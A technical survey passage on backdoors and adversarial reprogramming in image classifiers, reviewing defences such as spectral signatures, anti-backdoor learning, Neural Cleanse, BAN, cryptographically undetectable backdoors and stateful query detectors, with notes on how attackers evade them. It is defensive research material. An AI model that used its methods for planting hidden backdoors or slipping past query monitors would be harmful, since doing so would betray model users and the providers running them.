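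Huang, Chen and colleagues tested BProm on 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks. Its AUROC averaged 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on traffic signs across eight attacks, although the meta-classifier had trained on only one of those attacks. On ImageNet, the average across four attacks was 0.957. Most of the methods they compared it with did worse, but many of those look for triggered images or poisoned training data rather than backdoored models. MM-BD, which also tests whole models, averaged 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on traffic signs.

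The high scores don't prove that class subspace inconsistency is the reason BProm works. The meta-classifier receives all the output probabilities, not just the accuracy, so it may rely on some other difference between clean and backdoored networks.

Huang, Chen and colleagues say BProm struggles when the attacker assigns a different target label to each class, as in Gu and colleagues' attack that made a network read every digit as the next one up. In that case, no single class's region has to border all the others. BProm was also less reliable against clean-label attacks.

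BProm's results depend on the setting in ways that the hypothesis doesn't explain. In one experiment with Blend on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000 at a poison fraction of 20% but only 0.607 at 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where BProm scored 1.000 against the attack at a poison fraction of 0.3%. The results also depend on the new task. When Huang, Chen and colleagues tested traffic-sign networks with house numbers instead of STL-10, the AUROC for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, dropped to 0.500, no better than guessing.

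### Would BProm detect BadBone?

BadBone's networks conflict with BProm's basic assumption, since they have a backdoor but are easier to reprogram, at least for the task the attacker prepared. The six defences in the BadBone paper do not include BProm, and nobody seems to have published a test of BProm on BadBone's networks.

Some of BadBone's results indicate that a backdoor can raise new-task accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the attacker prepared the network and which task the defender picks. If a defender chose CIFAR-10 as the new task for the ResNet-50 prepared for that task, accuracy would be about 91% instead of 52%, the opposite of BProm's warning sign. The ResNet-18 prepared with STL-10 was as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the original network, so its accuracy would give no warning either. The version whose trigger only had to cause some error reached 46.6%, a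 drop of 7.5 percentage points, and the network prepared with faces reached only 11.5%.

BProm might still detect BadBone, because its meta-classifier doesn't depend on accuracy alone. But the meta-classifier would have learned from shadow models with ordinary backdoors, and BadBone may affect the outputs differently. A defender could add BadBone-style networks to the shadow models, but this would require more training and prior knowledge of the attack.

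Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unknown how an attacker could train a network to reduce the inconsistency. BadBone's training might do this, because it directly improves the network's accuracy on clean, reprogrammed images, although it was designed to keep the network useful to victims, not to evade BProm. The training covers only tasks that the attacker expects. A defender could make evasion harder by choosing the new task at random after receiving the network, but would need to choose among tasks on which BProm is reliable. The result for house numbers and WaNet shows that it is unreliable on some tasks.

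## Defences against backdoors

A defender can look for traces of a backdoor in the training data, the trained weights or the model's behaviour. BProm, for example, reprograms a model and checks its outputs for signs of a backdoor. A company that trains its own model can examine all three, but someone who downloads a model can examine only its weights and behaviour. Attackers who know what a detection method assumes about these traces can often design an attack that violates the assumption.

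### Traces in the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned examples as outliers in what the network has learned:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal representations $R(x_i)$ of all training examples with that label, and subtract their average $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most.
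4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, $\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones, and each representation consists of two numbers. The first number has a variance of 1 in both groups. The second is 0 for clean examples and 10 for poisoned ones, so its variance across the class is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75. The second number is therefore the direction of greatest variation, and the scores are 0.25 for clean examples and 90.25 for poisoned ones. If the second number were 3 for poisoned examples, its variance would be only 0.43. The method would then use the first number, which is unrelated to the trigger, and would mostly remove clean examples.

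Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The distance this guarantee requires grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 11$\sigma$ at 5% to about 35$\sigma$ at 0.5%.

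They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In one attack, 250 cat pictures falsely labelled "horse" gave the trigger a 99.8% success rate. The method removed all 250, and the retrained network gave the attacker's label to 1.0% of triggered images, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In a weaker attack, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

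The same calculation failed on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak. It worked on late layers because the network had learned to respond strongly to the trigger. The defence therefore depends on the network learning the trigger as a feature.

The spectral signatures defence fails when poisoned and clean examples have similar representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack designed to make them similar. In its tests, the attacker's class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers specified that class as the one to search. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those was poisoned. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

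Anti-backdoor learning uses the fast fall in loss on poisoned examples that *BackdoorBench* describes. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, observed it in all nine attacks they examined. In six of them, the average loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two passes through the data. Clean examples catch up later, so the method holds them back. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it minimises

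$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the example's label. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above the threshold, but raises it again once it drops below. Clean examples tend to stay near the threshold, while many poisoned ones fall well below it.

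After 20 passes, the method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it raises the loss on those examples and lowers it on all the others.

When 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the method sets aside 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the training set with their false labels. Unlearning those 500 still usually removes the backdoor. This is further evidence that the network learns one rule for all the poisoned images, because otherwise unlearning some of them would have little effect on the rest.

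The defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. An ordinary network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 89.1%, so Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their models perform as well as models trained on purely clean data.

The method was less effective against triggers that blend into the whole image, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. It also failed against two of four attacks when 70% of the data was poisoned, but attacks that poison only a few images are a more realistic problem. If only 250 images are poisoned, at least half of the 500 that the method sets aside are clean, and the network unlearns those too.

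Khaddaj and colleagues look for poisoned examples through their influence on one another. As in their measurement of feature strength, they train 100,000 networks on random subsets $S'$ of the data. They then fit a linear formula for each image $z$:

$$f(z;S') \approx \sum_{i\in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The number $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training on image $i$ raises the model's output for the label of $z$. Since poisoned images raise this output for each other, the method searches for a group whose members influence each other much more than outsiders influence them. An exact search would take too long, so the method starts from many random groups and improves each by swapping images in and out. It then removes the images that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the dataset, and retrains the model.

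With 1.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an undefended network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. After the removal, the figure was 85.1%, the same as on clean images. Spectral signatures reached 31.0% in the same test. In all eight attack settings, the removal brought accuracy on triggered images within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, did slightly better in six of the eight, but reached only 71.3% in one of the others.

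Training 100,000 networks is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that no natural feature is stronger than the trigger. If one is, the method may remove genuine examples of that feature and keep the poison. Even when the method works, it discards many clean images, amounting to at least 8.5% of the dataset when 1.5% is poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

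### Traces in the weights

Someone who receives a finished network has no training data to filter, and retraining on clean examples may not help. Li and colleagues took a network with a BadNets backdoor, discarded the most suspicious-looking fifth of the training set, and continued training all layers on the rest. The attack success rate was still 99.1%. It was 11.2% for a network trained from scratch on the remaining data, so those data were nearly harmless. The old backdoor can survive for the reason seen in the two-dimensional classifier, where clean examples have no effect on the weight that responds to the trigger.

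In fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, the defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active units and retrains the rest on clean data. The method assumes that the backdoor depends on units that clean images hardly activate, like the sticker detectors Gu and colleagues found. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered the average attack success rate only from 97.7% to 75.1%, and the rate for BadNets remained at 99.98%. Fine-pruning fails when the trigger also activates units that the network needs for clean images, because deleting them would make it less accurate on those images.

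All these tests used convolutional networks. Existing defences do considerably worse on vision transformers, according to Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They looked for the backdoor in a direction of the model's internal activity instead of in single units. They took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, subtracted the clean image's activations from the triggered one's, and averaged the differences. After scaling the result to a length of 1, they removed this direction $\hat r$ from the weight matrices that write to the model's residual stream:

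$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

For example, if $\hat r$ is $(0,1)$, this sets the second row of each matrix to zero, so no layer can write in that direction.

On 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction to clean images' activations produced the attacker's label 93.7% of the time. A single direction therefore seems to control most of these backdoors.

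Computing it requires the trigger, which a real defender doesn't have, and Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend the procedure as a defence. They also tried a test that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It measures how closely the weights of the early layers align with the direction the model uses to recognise each class, and flags a class that stands out. The test takes about a minute per model. It easily detected WaNet and another subtle attack, but did not work at all on patch triggers, the simplest kind.

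### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to recover the trigger from the model's behaviour. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe the procedure. For each label $y$, the defender searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that turn clean images into that label:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\, y\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The mask determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and the term $\lambda|m|$ penalises large masks. Getting a clean network to label arbitrary pictures "horse" should require changes to much of the image, whereas a patch backdoor lets a few pixels produce the attacker's label. A label that needs a mask of only 10 pixels is therefore suspicious if the other nine labels need 90 to 110.

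Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and occupies the same pixels in every image. WaNet violates this assumption by slightly warping the whole image, which no small patch can imitate. Neural Cleanse also did no better than guessing on Jindal and colleagues' backdoored CLIP prompts.

Later methods search for the trigger in the network's internal features instead of in pixels. Xu and colleagues found that one of the best, BTI-DBF, may miss the BadNets attack, whose simple patch can leave only a small trace in those features. Their method, BAN, slightly changes the weights to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. A clean network's errors then spread over many labels, while a backdoored network's errors concentrate on the attacker's label. BAN also uses a mask to separate the features that carry the backdoor from the rest. Xu and colleagues report a detection rate about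 10% higher than BTI-DBF's on average.

### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

A defender who has found the trigger can train the network on triggered images with their correct labels until the trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that this may leave the backdoor in place, because other patterns can activate it too.

A linear classifier with three inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose clean data use only the first input, the weights are $(1,-1,-1)$ and the trigger is $(0,1,1)$. The trigger lowers every score by 2. The defender adds the example $(1,1,1)$ with its correct label, +. The weights $(1,-1,1)$ fit this example and all the clean data. With these weights, the original trigger no longer changes any score, but the pattern $(0,2,0)$ still lowers every score by 2.

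To find such patterns in deep networks, the researchers first computed a backdoor direction $d$, the average difference between the features $\varphi$ of triggered and clean images. Moving a clean image's features in this direction steadily raised the probability of the attacker's label, from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 60% of the way to the triggered features. For each image, the researchers then searched for a limited change to the pixels that maximises

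$$-L\big(f(x),\,y_t\big) + \beta\,\varphi(x)^\top d$$

The first term favours the attacker's label, and the second favours features that point in the backdoor direction. The tests covered two network designs, three image datasets and four kinds of backdoor. Two of the defences were BAN's repair step, which retrains a network while disturbing its weights, and NAD, which retrains it to imitate a clean one. The attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

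| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Unlearning the original trigger directly had a similar result. When the researchers tried to unlearn the new patterns and then searched again, the second search still succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, WaNet and Blend.

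These numbers do not prove that the backdoor survived. The new patterns differ for each image and come from a search that uses the network's gradients, so they are also adversarial examples, which exist for ordinary networks too. The paper reports that the original triggers had almost no effect on clean networks, but it does not report the same search for new patterns on those networks. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 63% to 88% is due to the backdoor. An ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction reached 98.2% on an undefended BadNets network, even with small changes to the pixels.

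A single new pattern that worked on most images would be much stronger evidence, and it would be more useful to an attacker who poisoned the data but never sees the finished weights. The paper leaves the search for such a pattern to future work. Still, the linear example shows that the paper's central argument is sound and that a low success rate for the original trigger does not show that the backdoor is gone.

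### When the learner knows the possible triggers

Instead of guarding against one trigger, a defender can try to guard against a whole class of them, such as all changes of at most 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Manoj and Blum proved what a learner gains from knowing a class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the attacker's trigger. They use a stricter measure of error, the robust loss:

$$L_{\mathcal F}(h,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\; \max_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbf{1}\big[h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\big]$$

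An example counts as an error if any trigger in the class makes the classifier $h$ predict a label different from the example's own. The class includes making no change.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the training set was $(1,0)$ labelled +, $(-1,0)$ labelled −, and the poisoned example $(1,2)$ labelled −. Ordinary training found weights that fit all three. Now suppose the learner knows that an attacker might add $(0,2)$ to an input. Under the robust loss, a classifier gets the first example right only if it also labels $(1,2)$ as +. The poisoned example is labelled −, so every classifier gets at least one of the three wrong, and the robust loss is at least 1/3.

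Theorem 14 generalises this. The learner minimises the robust loss on a large enough training set. If the minimum is low, the classifier will also resist the triggers in $\mathcal F$ on new inputs. If it is high, the learner rejects the data as poisoned. The theorem assumes that the learner can find the minimum, which may be computationally infeasible, and that the robust loss has a finite VC dimension.

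Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST with a faint X in the corner as the trigger. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most harmful permitted change to each image and trains on the result. With 0 as the attacker's label, they found:

| Poison fraction | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
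| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust loss on training data, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Error on clean test images, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

A learner who expected a robust loss of about 9% would notice one of 41%. They might overlook a loss of 13%, but the backdoor didn't work at the poison fraction that produced it.

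Theorems 17 and 18 connect robust learning with filtering, which means removing enough poisoned examples that a classifier can achieve low robust loss on the rest. According to Theorem 17, if at most a third of the data is poisoned, a learner who can filter it while keeping nearly all the clean examples can also learn a robust classifier by minimising the robust loss on the remaining examples.

Theorem 18 proves the converse, that a learner who can train robustly on poisoned data can also filter it. The learner splits the data into two halves, trains a robust classifier on each and uses it to check the other half. A robust classifier gives most poisoned examples their true label, so the learner deletes the examples whose label in the training set differs from the classifier's. To filter data with a poison fraction of $\alpha \le 1/6$, the learner needs a training method that tolerates a fraction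 of $2\alpha$. Because of this gap, filtering and robust training are only nearly equivalent. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and it extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently.

All three theorems assume that the learner knows $\mathcal F$, and this assumption is hard to satisfy. The class must contain the attacker's trigger but no change that alters an input's true label. To tell which changes alter the true label, the learner needs some knowledge of the true classifier, which it is still trying to find.

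The theorems offer no protection if the class of allowed changes is too small to include the attacker's trigger. A limit of 0.3 per pixel, for example, does not cover a bright sticker or one of Khaddaj and colleagues' hats. If the class is too large, even clean data have a high robust loss. Changing a tenth of a picture of a speed limit sign can turn a 30 into an 80, so a classifier that resists every change of that size can't tell the two signs apart. The method is most useful when the defender knows from other evidence how the attacker is limited, for example that only faint changes would escape notice.

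### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that defenders cannot detect some backdoors in a reasonable time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their scenario, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells customers a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the bank approves it.

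Their first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier, much like the circuit Ngo and colleagues later built. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require breaking the signature scheme. Testing the model's behaviour therefore won't reveal the backdoor, although someone who reads the network's code or weights might recognise the signature check.

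The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to networks of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random, then trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each product $g_i^\top k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the classification.

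To a defender without the key, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for telling the two apart would also efficiently solve a lattice problem, finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base encryption systems on it. If they are right, spectral signatures and every other efficient test would fail.

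Neither construction uses poisoned data, so there are no poisoned examples to filter out and the network has not memorised any. The company can train on exactly the data the bank supplied and follow the agreed procedure, except that it cheats when drawing the random numbers.

The second proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed, so it does not show that the same is possible in a deep network where training changes every layer. Unlike the backdoor in the first construction, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

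A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs, so that small changes to the input have little effect. It works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights.

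### What limiting memorisation would cost

Training networks to memorise less is not enough to prevent backdoors if it only stops them from storing single examples, because a network can learn a trigger as a rule from 250 examples. The defence would have to stop the network from learning rules that appear in only a small part of the data, and many of those rules are genuine.

One defence that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. With 100 parts, ten poisoned examples can affect at most ten models, so they cannot change the result if the winning label leads by more than 20 votes. But if the data include only ten photographs of a rare dog breed, at least 90 models are trained without them and will probably outvote the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues write that such methods substantially reduce accuracy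 and guarantee protection only against very few poisoned examples.

Reducing memorisation also does not stop backdoors that enter by another route, such as rigged random numbers, an added circuit or direct edits to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could guard against rigged random numbers by supplying the numbers and requiring the trainer to prove that the computation used them. However, they point out that such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, and that the approach is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the model.

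## Defences against reprogramming, and what carries over

An attacker who reprograms a network does not touch its training data or its weights, so a defender who inspects them finds no trace of the attack. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed ordinary, unpoisoned ImageNet classifiers. Filtering the data and retraining would only give the attacker another clean network to reprogram. Repairing the weights might spoil a program fitted to the old ones, but the attacker could train a new program for the repaired network. The one exception is a poisoned program, whose backdoor leaves traces in the program and in its training data.

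Reprogramming leaves traces in how someone uses the network. A black-box attacker sends thousands of near-copies of the same images while searching for a program, and afterwards every input carries the finished program. The outputs may also look odd. In the square-counting attack, the ten labels that stand for numbers are all fish or birds, so an account that receives only those labels would stand out. But the attacker could easily choose a less conspicuous set.

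### Adversarial training

A defender can also try to make the network itself harder to reprogram. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small harmful changes to its input, does this. After reprogramming, an adversarially trained Inception V3 still classified MNIST digits with 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" gives three likely reasons why adversarial training barely helped. First, an adversarial example has to cause a particular mistake, while a program has to give the network a new function. Second, adversarial training usually covers only small changes to an image, but a program can be large. Third, the defence may work only on data like the photographs the network trained on, and handwritten digits do not resemble them.

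This result comes from a single network and an easy task. The adversarial training also seems to have been mild, since it lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.6%, and stronger versions usually lower it more.

More recent results are less favourable to the attacker. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, trained visual prompts for ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training. They updated the output mapping throughout training to match the labels each network tended to give. The accuracies on the new tasks were:

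| New task | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50 | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ViT-S (vision transformer) | 77.5% | 14.3% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 53.9% | 17.6% |
| Traffic signs | ViT-S | 61.0% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 38.9% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-S | 34.2% | 11.3% |

Li and colleagues regard the low accuracy as a problem for honest users. They tried to fix it by merging the original labels into larger groups before applying the output mapping, but this raised ResNet-50's accuracy on traffic signs only from 17.6% to 19.5%.

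These results also cast doubt on Elsayed and colleagues' third reason, because some of the protection carried over to new kinds of data. When Li and colleagues attacked the reprogrammed ResNet-50 with adversarial examples, it still correctly classified 74% of the traffic signs it had classified correctly before the attack. Prompts on ordinary networks had no such resistance.

Adversarial training therefore seems to be a partial defence against reprogramming for harder tasks, though these experiments were not designed to test it as a defence. An attacker might do better with a more flexible program than the prompts Li and colleagues used. Adversarial training also lowers the model's accuracy on its original task.

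### Watching for similar queries

In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that monitors queries. They used a detector that other researchers had developed against adversarial examples. It is "stateful" because it stores what each user has sent.

It exploits the $q+1$ nearly identical queries that a black-box attacker sends for each training image to estimate a gradient. The detector works as follows:

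1. A small network $G$, called the similarity encoder, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training on pairs of ImageNet photographs moved pictures of the same class together and pictures of different classes apart.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same user that lie closest to the new one.
3. It raises an alarm if their average distance is below a threshold $\rho$:

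$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert G(x)-G(x_j)\rVert_2 < \rho$$

4. The service blocks the account. The attacker has to open another, and the detector starts again with an empty memory.

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would cause an alarm. The new tasks were grading diabetic eye disease and classifying skin lesions. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can test the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The detection rate is the number of alarms as a share of this maximum.

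For attackers who started from nothing, it was between 83% and 97%. Zheng and colleagues also tried a cheaper attack, in which the attacker first trains a program on a surrogate, a different network whose weights they know, and then adjusts it with a few queries to the target. The table compares the most thorough attack from nothing with the cheapest surrogate attack:

| New task and target | Starting point | Accuracy | Queries | Alarms | Detection rate |
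|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, AlexNet | Nothing | 79.3% | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0% |
| Eye disease, AlexNet | Surrogate | 80.0% | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7% |
| Eye disease, ResNet-50 | Nothing | 78.2% | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9% |
| Eye disease, ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 77.6% | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Nothing | 79.7% | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Surrogate | 78.7% | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% |
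| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | Nothing | 79.1% | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 75.9% | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective against surrogate attacks. The detection rate fell only moderately, but the number of alarms fell by more than 90% in all four cases, with little or no loss of accuracy in most of them. The number of alarms matters more to an attacker, who loses an account with each one.

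The real number of accounts may be much higher in both cases. Each query total equals the number of test images times $q+1$, which suggests a single pass over the test set. The training settings specify ten passes over 3,000 eye images. With $q = 55$, that would take 1.68 million queries and, at the same alarm rate, about 28,000 accounts.

An attacker who trains a program against published weights computes the gradients on their own computer, so the detector receives no queries during training. If the service runs the same network, the finished program works on it immediately. The detector then receives only one query for each image the attacker wants to classify.

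The detector might still react to those queries. In the surrogate attacks that used the fewest queries, $q$ was 5, so each image appeared in six queries. At least 45 of a query's 50 nearest neighbours must therefore have had a different eye or skin lesion in the middle, yet the detector raised most of the possible alarms. It evidently places different medical images with the same frame close together. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often it detects a finished program in use.

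They also did not test an honest user who uploads thousands of eye scans. The 0.1% false-alarm rate was measured on varied photographs from ImageNet, and eye scans may resemble one another enough to trigger the alarm even without an adversarial program. They do acknowledge that their detector had unlimited memory and that their attackers did not try to evade it.

### False alarms and evasion

Later work on similar detectors shows that both problems are serious. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight, which compares short digital fingerprints of images. They mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and stills from surveillance cameras. Blacklight detected 97% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, but its false positive rates were 31% and 42%, mostly because of the camera stills.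 When they adjusted it to avoid false positives, it detected only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

Blacklight was also easy to evade. Lee and colleagues got the attack past it by changing one pixel in every short stretch of the image, just enough to alter the fingerprints. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes the same two weaknesses in detectors that compare queries one pair at a time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch for a given rate of false positives.

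After finding a group of similar queries, Lee and colleagues' own method also tests whether the model's confidence scores for them are correlated over time. Scores for camera stills should vary independently, but an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores drift. They found all the attack queries this way, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.

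All these attacks tried to get a single image misclassified, and it is unclear whether the second test would detect reprogramming. BAR, the black-box method of Tsai and colleagues, makes random changes around one program, and each change is chosen without using the model's answers to the others. Its scores should drift only from one training step to the next, while the images also keep changing.

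### Randomised networks

Apart from adversarial training, the first defence that researchers tested against reprogramming makes the network unpredictable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, split a network into blocks and trained up to 30 versions of each, with the same structure but different weights. For every input, the network picks one version of each block at random. With two blocks and 30 versions of each, there are 900 possible paths, and a program has to work on nearly all of them.

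The two-unit network from earlier shows why this can help. Suppose it switches at random between the scores $|x-p|-1$ and $|x+p|-1$. Without a program, $p$ is zero and the two paths always agree. With $p = 2$, the first path labels the inputs 0, 2 and 4 as +, −, +, but the second labels them all +. No program can produce +, −, + on both paths, because labelling the input 2 as − on both would require $p$ to be within 1 of both 2 and −2.

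Wang and colleagues tried to reprogram a small CIFAR-10 network to read MNIST digits. Elsayed and colleagues' frame worked poorly on this network, so they used a more flexible input transformation, which reached 90.5% or 95.1% accuracy depending on its size. Random switching reduced this accuracy significantly, and by more than the other randomised defences they tried, such as adding noise inside the network. Accuracy on the original task fell from 79.2% to no lower than 78.7%.

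The attacker in this test had white-box access, which makes the result more impressive. But Wang and colleagues did not report results against a reprogramming attacker who adapts to the defence, for instance by averaging gradients over many paths. They did test such attackers in their experiments on adversarial examples, where averaging helped the attacker only slightly.

Nobody seems to have tested random switching against black-box reprogramming. It should interfere with BAR, which compares the losses before and after a tiny change. If the path switches between the two queries, the switch could alter the loss far more than the tiny change does. The attacker could average repeated queries, but would need to make many more queries.

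### Coarser outputs and query limits

A service can also truncate its confidence scores or add noise to them. Lee and colleagues write that this is an easy way to stop attacks that rely on the scores, but they did not test it.

Truncating the probabilities makes the attack harder but does not rule it out, as the two-unit network shows. In the earlier example, the attacker estimated the slope of the loss by moving $p$ from 1 to 1.01, which changes the probabilities of + for the three inputs from 0.500, 0.500 and 0.881 to 0.502, 0.498 and 0.880. If the service rounds to whole percentages, both sets become 50%, 50% and 88%, so the estimated slope is zero and the search stops. If the attacker moves $p$ to 1.1 instead, the rounded probabilities are 52%, 48% and 87%, and the estimated slope is −0.67. The true slope is −0.88, so the estimate is rough but has the right sign.

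Hiding the scores completely does not always stop an attacker either. Neekhara and colleagues' black-box attack on text classifiers needed only the predicted label. Hiding scores seems to work better for images. Zhang and colleagues' method, AReS, which trains a local network to copy a service's answers, gained almost nothing from labels alone.

Returning only one label also limits which new tasks are possible. A content filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe" can separate at most two new classes per query. With probabilities, an attacker can separate more classes than the model has labels, as when Neekhara and colleagues sorted texts into 14 categories using three labels. But many honest customers need the probabilities too, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

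Price has not been much of an obstacle to reprogramming. Tsai and colleagues paid only about $23 to reprogram Clarifai's content filter. A limit of 1,000 queries per account would have forced them to open 24 accounts or give up, but it would not affect AReS, which needed only 160 queries for the satellite images. Those queries are ordinary, distinct photographs with no program added, so a similarity detector would be unlikely to flag them.

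Query limits can prevent the theft of computing, even if they cannot stop an attacker from learning something from the answers. A provider that charges for every query loses less, because the attacker pays for the computing. Charging does not help with the other danger Elsayed and colleagues described, that an attacker might use the model for a task the provider's rules forbid.

### Input checks and other proposals

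*Input sanitisation* means altering every input before it reaches the model, for example by blurring or cropping it. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper about a different black-box attack, states that sanitisation disrupts reprogramming but gives no measurement. Sanitisation probably does disrupt programs trained without it, since cropping the edge of an image removes a program that consists of a frame. But a black-box attacker who searches for a program by querying the live service trains on images that have passed through the sanitiser, so training can adapt the program to it. A white-box attacker who knows how the sanitiser works can include it in training.

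Screening for suspicious images has a similar problem. A large frame of coloured noise is easy to spot, but Elsayed and colleagues' small or hidden programs are not. Those programs were less accurate, so screening could still force an attacker to use a worse one. Elsayed and colleagues expected better hiding methods to make detection even harder.

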